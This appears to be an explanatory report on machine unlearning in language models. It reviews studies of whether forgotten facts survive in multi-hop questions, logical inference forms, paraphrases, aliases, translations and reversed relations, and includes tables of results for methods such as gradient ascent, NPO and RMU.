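# Multi-hop and logical consistency in making language models forget facts

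## What does it mean for a language model to forget a fact?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen information while keeping the rest. For a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that information might be a private person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel or a technique for making a virus more contagious. Privacy law first motivated the field. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a right to be forgotten, so when someone asks a company to delete their personal data, the company may have to remove it from any model trained on it as well as from its files. Copyright lawsuits and fears of misuse have since become further reasons for unlearning.

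A language model doesn't store each fact as a separate record that can be deleted, as a database does. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting knowledge as distributed and redundant, meaning that one fact depends on many weights and the model can often reach it by more than one route. The same weights are also used for other knowledge and abilities. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with the words "My name is". Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" at that point mostly damages its understanding of the phrase "my name is".

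To pick out a single piece of knowledge, many researchers write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Tesla, chief executive officer, Elon Musk). In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) treat a model as having a fact if it can supply the object when given the subject and the relation, for instance by answering "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" They count the fact as forgotten once the model can no longer do this. The target fact is the triple that someone wants the model to forget.

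This tests only the model's answers. A model can fail because it has lost the fact, because it has learned to refuse, or because the training has badly damaged the model. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) uses a somewhat different test for whole passages of text. It counts a passage as forgotten when the model reproduces it no better than the average passage that was not in its training data.

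To carry out a request to forget something, a developer usually prepares two sets of examples, a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material to keep. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test that follows this plan. The researchers invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with GPT-4's help, and trained models on all of them. The models then had to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Because the authors do not exist, the researchers knew exactly where the models had learned about them. Maini and colleagues note that finding the right forget set is itself difficult outside such a test, since training text runs to trillions of word fragments and nobody knows everything in it.

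The ideal result is the model that retraining without the forget set would produce, known as the retrained reference. Developers rarely produce it because of the cost. Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 hours of GPU time to train, whereas Eldan and Russinovich made it forget the Harry Potter books in about one hour of GPU time. A company would also have to retrain for every new request. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) still describes retraining as the gold standard and as prohibitively expensive for modern models. Developers instead use approximate unlearning, a brief adjustment meant to bring the model close to the retrained reference, generally without a guarantee that it will.

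Some researchers think the word "unlearning" now covers too much. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, with success measured against the retrained reference. They would call other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal, according to their aim. Their complaint is especially relevant to facts, because a request to forget a fact does not come with a list of the texts the model learned it from. Work on connected facts mostly keeps the wider usage, in which unlearning is any change meant to make the model lose the fact.

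### The methods in outline

Most of the methods that appear in the experiments are forms of fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a finished model.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Training lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next word a low probability. Jang and colleagues instead raised the loss on the text they wanted the model to forget, and reported little damage to their larger models. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found on the TOFU benchmark that gradient ascent keeps changing the model just as strongly after the model has forgotten the text, so it soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

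Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to address the collapse of models during unlearning. NPO adapts preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, but uses only the worse one, here the answer to forget. The loss for each example is (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer, p₀ is the original model's probability for it, and β is a setting. As p shrinks, the loss levels off, so the example changes the model less and the model collapses much more slowly.

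Preference training can teach a model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer for questions from the forget set, usually through a standard algorithm called direct preference optimization (DPO). Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and instead trained their models directly to give one of a hundred versions of "I don't know". This training changes a model's answers but doesn't necessarily remove what it has learned.

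*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) describes how to make a model forget by subtracting a task vector from its weights. The developer trains a copy of the model heavily on the target material. The task vector is the copy's weights minus the original's, and the developer subtracts a multiple of it from the original: new weights = original − α · (copy − original). The method cut toxic text from 4.8% to 0.8% of a GPT-2 model's output, though producing toxic text is a broader behavior than recalling a single fact.

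The Who's Harry Potter method also starts from an overtrained copy, and uses it to identify which words depend on the books. Eldan and Russinovich then replaced names specific to the books with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), recorded what the model predicted for the altered text, and trained it to predict the same for the original text. When prompted afterwards for Harry's two best friends, the model generated "a talking cat and a dragon".

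Representation misdirection (RMU) changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) adjusted a few layers so that the activations for hazardous text moved away from their usual values while those for ordinary text stayed close to them. Their early version, CUT, steered activations for hazardous text towards those of a model told that it is a novice. Later papers, including *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), credit the group with the method under the name RMU.

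Many of these methods also train the model in the normal way on a retain set, the examples it should keep, while it unlearns the forget set. In Maini and colleagues' trials, the methods that used retain examples did better than those that did not, but the models lost some general ability with all four methods tested.

The damage, or collateral loss, is most likely to affect facts near the target. When Maini and colleagues combined gradient ascent with retain training to make a model forget 5% of the invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors deteriorated most, those about real authors less, and those about the world in general hardly at all. Li and colleagues lowered a model's score on biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. So when a connected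 fact disappears along with the target, the cause may be either consistent forgetting or collateral loss.

### Three kinds of connected fact

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use an invented family to explain their concern. Camila Flores has a husband, Xavier Ross, and a child, Wyatt Ross. Suppose Camila asks a developer to make a model forget that Wyatt is her child. The target fact is (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross), and the developer works on the model until it no longer gives Wyatt's name when asked "Who is Camila Flores's child?"

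The model may still hold (Wyatt Ross, mother, Camila Flores). This report calls such a triple an equivalent, meaning the target fact expressed through an alias, a paraphrase, a reversed relation or another language. (Strictly, this reversal also relies on Camila being a woman, since "child" alone does not distinguish mothers from fathers.) Few people would say that Camila's request had succeeded if the model still held this triple. The remaining uncertainty is technical, about whether training against one wording also affects the others.

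A single-hop question needs one fact, while a multi-hop question needs two or more facts in a chain. "Where was Camila Flores's child born?" is a multi-hop question. It needs the target fact, that Wyatt is Camila's child, and a fact that nobody asked to remove, that Wyatt was born in Oregon (an invented birthplace). That Camila's child was born in Oregon is a consequence, which is something that follows from the target fact together with other facts. If the model still answers "Oregon", the target may have survived in some form. But the model may also have learned the whole answer from a text that stated it, or have guessed it from Camila's home state.

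It is also less clear whether Camila's request covers the consequences of the fact. Yoon and colleagues use a public fact as an example, asking whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. The answer depends on what the request was meant to achieve, so better training cannot settle it.

The last kind lies on the other side of the target. The model has also learned (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) and (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross). These are supporting facts, facts other than the target from which someone can deduce or guess it. Wu and colleagues write the inference as a rule:

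(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

With Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z, the rule yields the target. Even if the developer removes the target perfectly, anyone who gets both supporting facts out of the model can still infer it. The inference could be wrong, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but for Camila's privacy a good guess may be nearly as bad as a proof. To block the inference, the developer has to remove a true fact that Camila never mentioned. Removing either supporting fact would be enough, but her request gives no ground for choosing between her marriage and Xavier's fatherhood, and Xavier might well object to removing the second. Supporting facts therefore raise the question of how much other knowledge a request can justify destroying.

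The kinds also interact, because a model that had lost the target could rebuild it from the marriage and the fatherhood, go on to Wyatt's birthplace, and answer "Oregon". A correct answer to the birthplace question therefore doesn't prove that the unlearning failed to remove the target.

### How the question arose

Researchers came to these problems late, partly because much of the early work on unlearning dealt with a simpler one, which was making image classifiers forget a whole category, such as cats or ships. In 2022, Jang and colleagues applied unlearning to language models, with specific strings of text as the targets. Maini and colleagues followed in January 2024 with TOFU, which used separate questions about separate people. They asked whether forgetting would extend to other phrasings, but their task was to forget everything about a person, and they left removing a single fact for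 later work.

Shah and colleagues later compared five of the earlier benchmarks: the Harry Potter test, TOFU, Li and colleagues' WMDP, MUSE (on books and news) and RWKU (on knowledge about the real world). None contained a multi-hop test, so a method could score well on any of them even if the model could still use the supposedly forgotten fact to answer a longer question.

Two papers from October 2024 directly addressed the connections between facts. Choi and colleagues studied chains of facts, and Wu and colleagues studied deductions. Neither group considered the scope of forgetting settled. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that people may disagree about how many links in a chain a model should forget, or whether it should forget some multi-hop knowledge at all, because facts connect to one another with no obvious stopping point. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a January 2026 survey, lists defining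 what a model should lose and what it should keep among the field's persistent challenges. In September 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues found in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that reported results depend on how researchers construct the target, which data they retain and how they test for recovery.

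## Can a model still use a forgotten fact inside a longer question?

A model can often still use a forgotten fact inside a longer question, though how often depends on the model, the method used to make it forget and the kind of question, and some of the right answers are probably guesses. To test this, researchers train a model to stop giving a fact it knows when asked for it directly, then ask a longer question that seems to need that fact.

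### Chains of two to four facts

Choi and colleagues took their facts from *MQuAKE* (2023), a dataset for testing knowledge editing with multi-hop questions such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" They ignored the dataset's edits and divided the original facts into a forget set and a retain set. Each question relied on a chain of two to four facts, and a chain in the forget set usually contained only one fact that the model was supposed to forget. They excluded from the forget set any fact that occurred in more than two multi-hop questions, so their results don't cover the most heavily connected facts.

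They ran gradient ascent, DPO and NPO on two chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Microsoft's smaller Phi-3.5-Mini. Without retain training, every method ruined both models within one pass over the forget set. The table covers the runs with retain training in which the models had to forget 5% of the facts. It shows probing accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the model ranks the correct object first.

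| Model and method | Direct, forget set | Multi-hop, forget set | Direct, retain set | Multi-hop, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 99.2 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 66.8 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama, DPO | 65.4 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| Llama, NPO | 66.8 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| Phi, original | 89.1 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 81.5 |
| Phi, gradient ascent | 34.9 | 80.9 | 65.8 | 85.3 |
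| Phi, DPO | 38.8 | 91.1 | 81.1 | 95.1 |
| Phi, NPO | 36.6 | 88.5 | 73.3 | 90.2 |

Llama's multi-hop scores suggest that unlearning worked poorly, but Llama had barely forgotten the direct facts either. It still ranked the right answer first for about two thirds of them, so one would expect it to still answer many of the longer questions that depend on them. Choi and colleagues gave the forgetting part of Llama's training a weight of only 0.1, against 0.4 for Phi, because Llama was more sensitive to unlearning.

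The contrast is clearer in Phi. Gradient ascent cut its accuracy on direct questions from 89.1% to 34.9%, but its accuracy on chains containing those facts fell only from 81.4% to 80.9%. With DPO and NPO, accuracy on these chains rose. It also rose on chains of retained facts, probably because Phi had seen too little of this kind of material and the retain training gave it practice.

Choi and colleagues also compared the models' written answers with the correct ones using ROUGE-L recall, a measure of overlap. After gradient ascent, Phi's score on the forget chains fell by about half, from 52.6 to 26.6, but its score on chains of retained facts fell almost as far, from 53.8 to 30.8. Phi had become worse at writing answers to multi-hop questions in general. Neither measure shows much forgetting specific to chains through the target facts.

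Choi and colleagues found that multi-hop accuracy fell further with a larger forget set, but they concluded that this probably came from a general loss of knowledge rather than from forgetting that spread along the chains. With NPO on Llama, enlarging the forget set from 1% to 10% of the facts lowered accuracy on the forget chains from 92.3% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the retained chains also fell, from 96.7% to 84.1%, and the gap between the two stayed at around five points throughout. Phi under gradient ascent is a partial exception, since its gap widened from 0.3 to 7.4 points.

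### Forgetting too little and too much

Models that have forgotten the direct facts to such different degrees are hard to compare. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHUN*, avoided this problem by stopping training once a model's accuracy on the target questions fell to about 33%, the level expected from guessing among three options.

The dataset has 664 questions about single facts concerning 200 famous people, such as Tom Cruise's country of citizenship. It also has 1,992 paraphrases and 1,714 multi-hop questions, such as which continent Tom Cruise's country is in, to test whether a model forgets enough. Another 4,671 questions, which share only an answer with a target question, test whether it forgets too much. For example, a model that forgets Tom Cruise's citizenship should still know that Andy Warhol was American.

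The paper also contains a formal definition of superficial unlearning. Every question relies on a set of triples. Let F be all the triples behind the questions in the forget set, and let Q be the triples behind some other question that the original model answered correctly. The unlearning is superficial if

(F ∩ Q ≠ ∅ and the model still answers correctly) or (F ∩ Q = ∅ and the model no longer does).

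The first half of the definition covers the failure that Choi and colleagues looked for, in which the model can still answer a question that shares a triple with the forget set. The second half covers collateral loss, which "superficial" would not normally suggest. Taken literally, the definition makes a method superficial if it has one failure of either kind. Probably every existing method does, so it is more useful to know how often each failure happens. The definition also counts a correct answer to a question whose chain of facts includes the target as a failure, however the model arrived at it.

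The multi-hop score averages the accuracy on chains the model should keep and 100 minus the accuracy on chains it should lose. A model that answers every chain correctly scores 50, and so does a model that answers none correctly. To score well above 50, a model must answer far more of the chains it should keep than of the chains it should lose.

Before unlearning, Google's Gemma-2 2B scored 48.7. Six existing methods scored between 48.3 and 53.2. The best was gradient ascent with retain training, whose score of 53.2 means that the model's accuracy was only 6.4 points higher on the chains to keep than on the chains to lose. On direct questions, the same model was 43.6 points more accurate on other people's facts than on paraphrases of the target questions. The method therefore hardly separated the target from other facts in chains, although it did so quite well in direct questions. The researchers'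 own method, KLUE, which adjusts only the neurons most closely tied to the target, scored 58.2. On questions with three links, none of the four methods they tested, including KLUE, scored above 50.

The same methods also removed too much. Gradient ascent without retain training lowered Gemma's accuracy on the same-answer questions from 79.6% to 37.2%, close to guessing. Yang, Kim and colleagues call this shortcut unlearning, because the model has learned to avoid an answer whatever the question. When they used gradient ascent with retain training to make the model forget that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, the probability of "Los Angeles" as the birthplace of Jamie Grace, who was unrelated to the request, fell from 0.56 to 0.26. When the same method made the model forget Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, however, the probability of "United States dollar" as her country's currency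 stayed at 0.58.

### Six forms of question

Chains are only one way to reach a fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in six logical forms for *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, including the chain, or hypothetical syllogism. All the examples below except the one about Voldemort are theirs, some slightly reworded.

| Form | Inference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | A leads to B and B to C, so A leads to C | In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? (France, therefore Europe) |
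| Modus ponens | If A then B; A; so B | What is Harry Potter responsible for as a Quidditch Seeker? (Catching the Snitch) |
| Leibniz's law | x is y, so what is true of x is true of y | Which school did Lord Voldemort attend? (He is Tom Riddle, who went to Hogwarts) |
| Conjunctive composition | Two things share a property | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (Both are owls) |
| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B; not A; so B | If the Minister is not Scrimgeour, who is it? (Fudge) |
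| Modus tollens | If A then B; not B; so not A | If any student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and X won't, what can we conclude? (X is not Dumbledore's student) |

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The original models did better on some forms than on others, so the researchers measured forgetting relative to each model's original accuracy, as 100 × (1 − accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before). A score of 0 means accuracy did not change, 100 means the model lost every correct answer, and a negative score means accuracy went up. The results for Llama are as follows.

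| Method | Direct | Chain | Modus ponens | Leibniz's law | Conjunctive | Disjunctive | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 76.7 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 44.3 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 52.7 | 39.8 | 69.4 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | −26.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 6.8 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
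| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | −54.8 | 61.5 | 72.5 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

(PALU acts on the model's predictions at a few sensitive words, and attention shifting reduces the attention it pays to important words in the forget set.)

The scores vary widely across question forms. The task vector scores 59.0 on direct questions and 63.5 on chains but only 27.6 on modus tollens, so a developer who tested only the first two might overestimate how far the forgetting carried over. The two Qwen models show the same weakness, with the smaller scoring 70.5 on chains and 40.6 on modus tollens, and the larger 76.8 and 52.1. By contrast, gradient ascent on Llama hurt modus tollens most.

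Forgotten facts do not always survive better in chains than in direct questions, either. Gradient ascent on Llama scores 82.8 on chains and 72.0 on direct questions, and across the three models, chains show the larger relative loss in eight of the 18 combinations of model and method. This seems to contradict Choi and colleagues, but a larger loss on chains need not mean more thorough forgetting. General damage to a model tends to hurt chains more than direct questions because a chain needs several steps to go right. Choi and colleagues could check for this because they also had chains of retained facts. Qian and colleagues measured general reasoning separately, but none of their three measures scores chains of retained facts.

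Some of the figures are hard to explain as forgetting. After RMU, Llama kept most of its correct answers to direct questions but lost 87.9% of those to conjunctive ones. If the model still has most of the facts, it has most likely become worse at answering conjunctive questions. The negative scores also suggest that something other than forgetting affects the results, since training a model to forget facts is unlikely to teach it those facts. The published example of modus tollens contains both of its premises, so a model could answer it without knowing anything about Dumbledore. A low score on that form may therefore not indicate a leak, depending on how many of its questions also supply both premises.

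### Does a right answer show that the fact survived?

In one example from Choi and colleagues, the original Llama, before any unlearning, was asked which continent the home country of Castres Olympique, a French rugby club, is in. It wrote that the United Kingdom is in Europe, naming the right continent despite having the wrong country. A model that had truly forgotten the club's nationality could presumably also name the right continent.

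Guesses like this are easy in the datasets behind these experiments. One FaithUn question is which country LeBron James's sport comes from, and the options are the United States, Japan and the Ryukyu Kingdom. A model can choose correctly without knowing that James plays basketball. In MQuAKE, the two ends of a chain often appear together in ordinary text. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checked 3,000 MQuAKE chains against Wikipedia and found the first and last items together for more than two thirds of them. "Twitter" and "United States of America" co-occur over 35,000 times, so a model may well name the country of citizenship of Twitter's chief executive without considering who that is. The paper attributes about 20% of failures in multi-hop editing to such shortcuts. In those cases the model gave the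 new answer to every single-hop question but the old answer to the whole chain.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove questions that a model could answer by guessing. In one of its examples, a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model might correctly answer the United States just because Johansson is American or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. The researchers dropped any question whose first and last items appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They then took the subject out of each remaining question, leaving, for example, "the year the person was born", and excluded the question if the model still got it right.

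They applied these filters to 41 models, which had to answer without writing down the middle fact. When a model knew both facts, it answered correctly about a third as often as on a similar set of questions without the filters. The best models answered over 80% of questions correctly when the middle fact was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Many of FaithUn's chains run through a country, where guessing is easy but models are also good at joining two facts, so accuracy on these chains doesn't show which of the two happened. Neither Choi and colleagues nor the FaithUn team describes filtering out guessable questions, so an unknown part of the accuracy that remained in their experiments is not evidence that the knowledge remained.

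However, guessing can't account for everything. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, including that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Their indirect questions don't name the shuttle, such as one about how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. That number is hard to guess. It is also the target fact itself, whereas most of the other experiments used questions whose answers follow from the target fact. They counted a fact as known if the model gave it in response to any of 15 wordings of a question. After RMU, direct questions revealed 4% of the facts, and direct and indirect questions together revealed 80%.

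The other methods leaked much less in that experiment. NPO went from 16% to 28% when the researchers added the indirect questions, and a method called JensUn stayed at 0%. When Peleg and colleagues used a training set with more varied questions, though still no indirect ones, NPO's figures fell to 8% without the indirect questions and 12% with them. RMU's figure with the indirect questions added fell only to 68%. So leaks through indirect questions are avoidable, at least for a small set of facts about one event.

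Another way to deal with guessing is to read the model's reasoning, which can give much better evidence than a right answer alone. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) describe an unnamed person by one fact and ask which of several other facts is true of the same person. They trained Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning, to forget Elon Musk, and tested it on questions that the original model had solved by identifying him. After unlearning with three methods, it still chose correctly 58% to 69% of the time, and Musk's name appeared in about nine out of ten of its reasoning traces. In one trace, it named Musk to get from the Hyperloop to Neuralink.

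For two of the three methods, though, the model's direct answers about Musk overlapped with the correct ones nearly as much as before unlearning, so it may not have forgotten him. The third method, NPO, gives a clearer result because it cut the overlap from 0.31 to 0.11, and the model still named Musk in 92% of its traces.

Maharjan and Liu also took 50 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly and told the model not to mention the person's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%, which suggests that the model had been using the name to find the answer, although such an odd instruction might disrupt its reasoning anyway. With little-known people, the name never appeared, and the unlearned models still chose correctly 60% to 90% of the time. Maharjan and Liu take this as a sign that the models link a person's attributes directly to each other. The correct answers could also come from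 recall that the models don't write down, or partly from guesswork, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

The opposite mistake is to credit a method with forgetting when it has only made the model less able. After the same unlearning of Musk, Llama-3-8B answered just 35% to 40% of the questions about him, but its score on questions about related people and companies, which it should have kept, also fell, from 100% to between 37% and 52%. With NPO the two figures were 35% and 36.5%, so almost none of the loss was specific to Musk. Qian and colleagues report something similar for PALU on Llama. PALU achieved their best overall forgetting score, 93.0, but the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of general reasoning problems, fell by half. (The 93.0 is also hard to reconcile with PALU's scores on the separate question forms, the highest of which is 80.6.) A model weakened this much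 will fail many multi-hop questions whether or not it still has the facts.

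## Does forgetting carry over to other names, wordings and languages?

Forgetting usually carries over to new wordings of the same question, but often only partly. It carries over to other languages very unevenly, and developers may have to remove the reversed form of a relation separately. The case for consistent forgetting is strongest for rewordings, translations and reversals, because they express the target fact itself rather than something that follows from it.

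Suppose the target fact is (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), and the direct question is "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" The same fact also answers these questions:

| Kind of equivalent | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which woman gave birth to Tom Cruise? |
| Alias | Who is Thomas Cruise Mapother IV's mother? |
| Description | Who is the mother of the star of *Top Gun*? |
| Reversed relation | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? |
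| Translation | Qui est la mère de Tom Cruise ? |

Some of these need a little more than the target fact. For the alias, the model must also connect Cruise's two names. The description relies on a separate fact about a film, so strictly speaking it creates a chain of two facts. Most people would still see it as another way of naming Cruise, and no forget set can include every such description because there is no end to them.

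### New wordings and names

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, argue that unlearning should cover four kinds of question beyond the examples in the forget set. Three are equivalents: rephrased questions, questions that replace the subject's name, and reversed relations. The fourth is a consequence because it adds a step of reasoning. They built a benchmark, UGBench, around these questions and used it to test more than a dozen unlearning methods on three datasets.

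They found that unlearned models could still recall paraphrased answers. On TOFU, the models did worse on rephrased questions than on the original ones, so the forgetting may have carried over to some extent, although the models had also been trained on the original wording and probably knew it better to begin with. They still gave the correct answers a far higher probability than a retrained reference did. Wang and colleagues also found target facts in the models' intermediate layers, the stages of computation between the question and the answer, which a test of the answers alone would miss. (They propose a method of their own, PERMU, to forget more thoroughly.)

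Still, paraphrases seem to be much less of a problem than multi-hop questions. In the FaithUn experiments, gradient ascent with retain training separated the target facts from facts about other people far better on paraphrased questions than on multi-hop ones.

The evidence on aliases is more mixed. When Qian and colleagues tested Llama, forgetting carried over almost fully to the Leibniz's law questions, such as the one about Voldemort, with gradient ascent, but less well with the task vector. Shah and colleagues also tested aliases.

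An obvious remedy is to add more wordings to the forget set. When Peleg and colleagues did this with NPO, the share of facts they could still recover with direct questions halved.

The wordings a model first learned a fact from also matter. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained three small models on facts about invented people, with each fact written in either one or three ways. They then unlearned some of the facts with gradient ascent or a task vector, using one or three new wordings, and tested the models on wordings used in neither training nor unlearning. Their score compares how fast the target facts and the other facts disappear as the unlearning gets stronger. A score of 0.5 means both disappear at about the same rate, so the method isn't selective.

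Target facts were harder to remove if the model had learned them from three wordings. But unlearning worked better when the facts to keep had three wordings, or when every fact did. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that varied text makes a model's knowledge more structured, so that one piece is easier to remove. However, a fact with three wordings also appears more often in the training data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and repetition.

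The layout of the training text had an even larger effect. When models learned from short passages that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, as an ordinary biography would, the score dropped to about 0.5 in nearly every case. It was roughly 0.6 or more when each text contained a single fact. Unlearning worked better if each fact in the passage had its own sentence, or if the developer wanted to remove everything in the passage.

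Models learn most facts about real people from text like those mixed passages. Tests such as TOFU, in which a model learns each fact from its own question and answer, may therefore make unlearning look easier than it would be in practice. But the experiment covered only facts that models learned in fine-tuning, and we don't know if the same holds for facts from their original training.

### Other languages

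In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on translation. They translated TOFU into nine languages with Google's translation service and trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on all ten versions. They then made the model forget two of the 200 invented authors in one language and tested it in every language.

They used gradient ascent with retain training, the same method plus a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions, and NPO. The table shows the results of unlearning in English. Each figure is the probability of the correct answer after unlearning as a percentage of its probability before. The last column gives the same measure for the authors the model was supposed to remember.

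| Tested in | Gradient ascent + retain | With drift penalty | NPO | Other authors, with drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 26 | 77.3 |
| French | 25 | 14 | 71 | 81.8 |
| Indonesian | 30 | 19 | 80 | 89.7 |
| Korean | 32 | 24 | 74 | 91.1 |
| Russian | 50 | 38 | 84 | 90.5 |
| Japanese | 63 | 55 | 90 | 90.7 |
| Hebrew | 66 | 56 | 88 | 92.4 |
| Arabic | 69 | 60 | 92 | 91.8 |
| Farsi | 72 | 65 | 95 | 92.6 |
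| Hindi | 88 | 81 | 98 | 95.2 |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly stays within the language in which it is done, which is a fair description of Hindi but not of French. With the drift penalty, the figure for French fell to 14% while the figure for the other authors stayed at 81.8%. A good deal of the forgetting therefore reached French, and collateral loss explains only a small part of the drop in French.

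The percentages also understate the losses because they are averages per token, the word fragments a model reads and writes. If each token of a ten-token answer becomes 71% as likely as before, the whole answer becomes only about 3% as likely. But it might still be the model's most likely answer, so a low percentage doesn't guarantee that the fact will stay hidden.

In one example, the fact to be forgotten was that the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After gradient ascent with retain training in English, the model answered an English question about his awards with a made-up "Pearl of the Persia award", but it still named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. After unlearning in French, it no longer gave the right answer in either language, but its French answer was a garbled name repeated over and over, which looks more like damage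 than forgetting.

How well forgetting transfers between two languages also depends on the direction. With the drift penalty, unlearning in English left 38% of the original probability in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left 20% in English. Unlearning in Indonesian left 6% in English, while unlearning in English left more than three times as much in Indonesian. A developer therefore can't assume that English is the best language for unlearning just because it is the model's strongest language.

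Farashah and colleagues tested whether similarity between languages explains how well forgetting carries over. Similar grammar was the best predictor they found, but its correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 account for at most about 16% of the variation. By their measure, English grammar is slightly closer to Hindi than to Korean, yet forgetting in English carried over far better to Korean. They also reject an earlier explanation by Taiming Lu and Philipp Koehn, who attributed the differences mainly to how much training text each language has.

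The experiment may have made transfer between languages look weaker than it would be for many real facts. The model learned about every author separately in all ten languages, so it had a French source for each French answer. If a model had learned a fact only from English text and used that knowledge to answer in French, unlearning the fact in English might remove it in both languages. A private person's address may appear in only one language, whereas famous people's lives are described in many.

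Unlearning stereotypes did carry over to other languages. Farashah and colleagues trained the same model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a stereotype about a nationality, and it chose fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This may have been easier because the model had to learn a general way of responding, while forgetting an author means losing particular facts. One sign of this is that when training didn't penalize changes in its answers to unrelated questions, the model tended to give neutral answers to those too.

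It is hard to say how far these results generalise. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, point out that studies of unlearning across languages are difficult to compare because they use different datasets and measures. They plan a shared test that includes Czech and Slovak, whose speakers can largely understand each other, and Greek, which has its own script.

### Reversed relations

A reversed relation differs from the other equivalents because the model may never have learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the same order. The largest model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts taught with the name first,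 the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description.

A model that learns "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A", a failure that Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse. The model can infer "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt, so it doesn't lack the logic. The researchers found a similar pattern with real facts when they asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name them 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. They suspected that its training text mentioned the celebrity first more often, but they couldn't check.

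Later work supports the idea that models fail at reversed questions because of the word order in their training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping units such as names intact. The models became far better at reversed questions. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical once the training data contained both orders.

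*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation using a simplified model, in which one block of weights maps A to B and another maps B to A. Training on "A is B" updates the first block but leaves the second at zero, so the model scores the right answer to a reversed question no higher than a wrong one.

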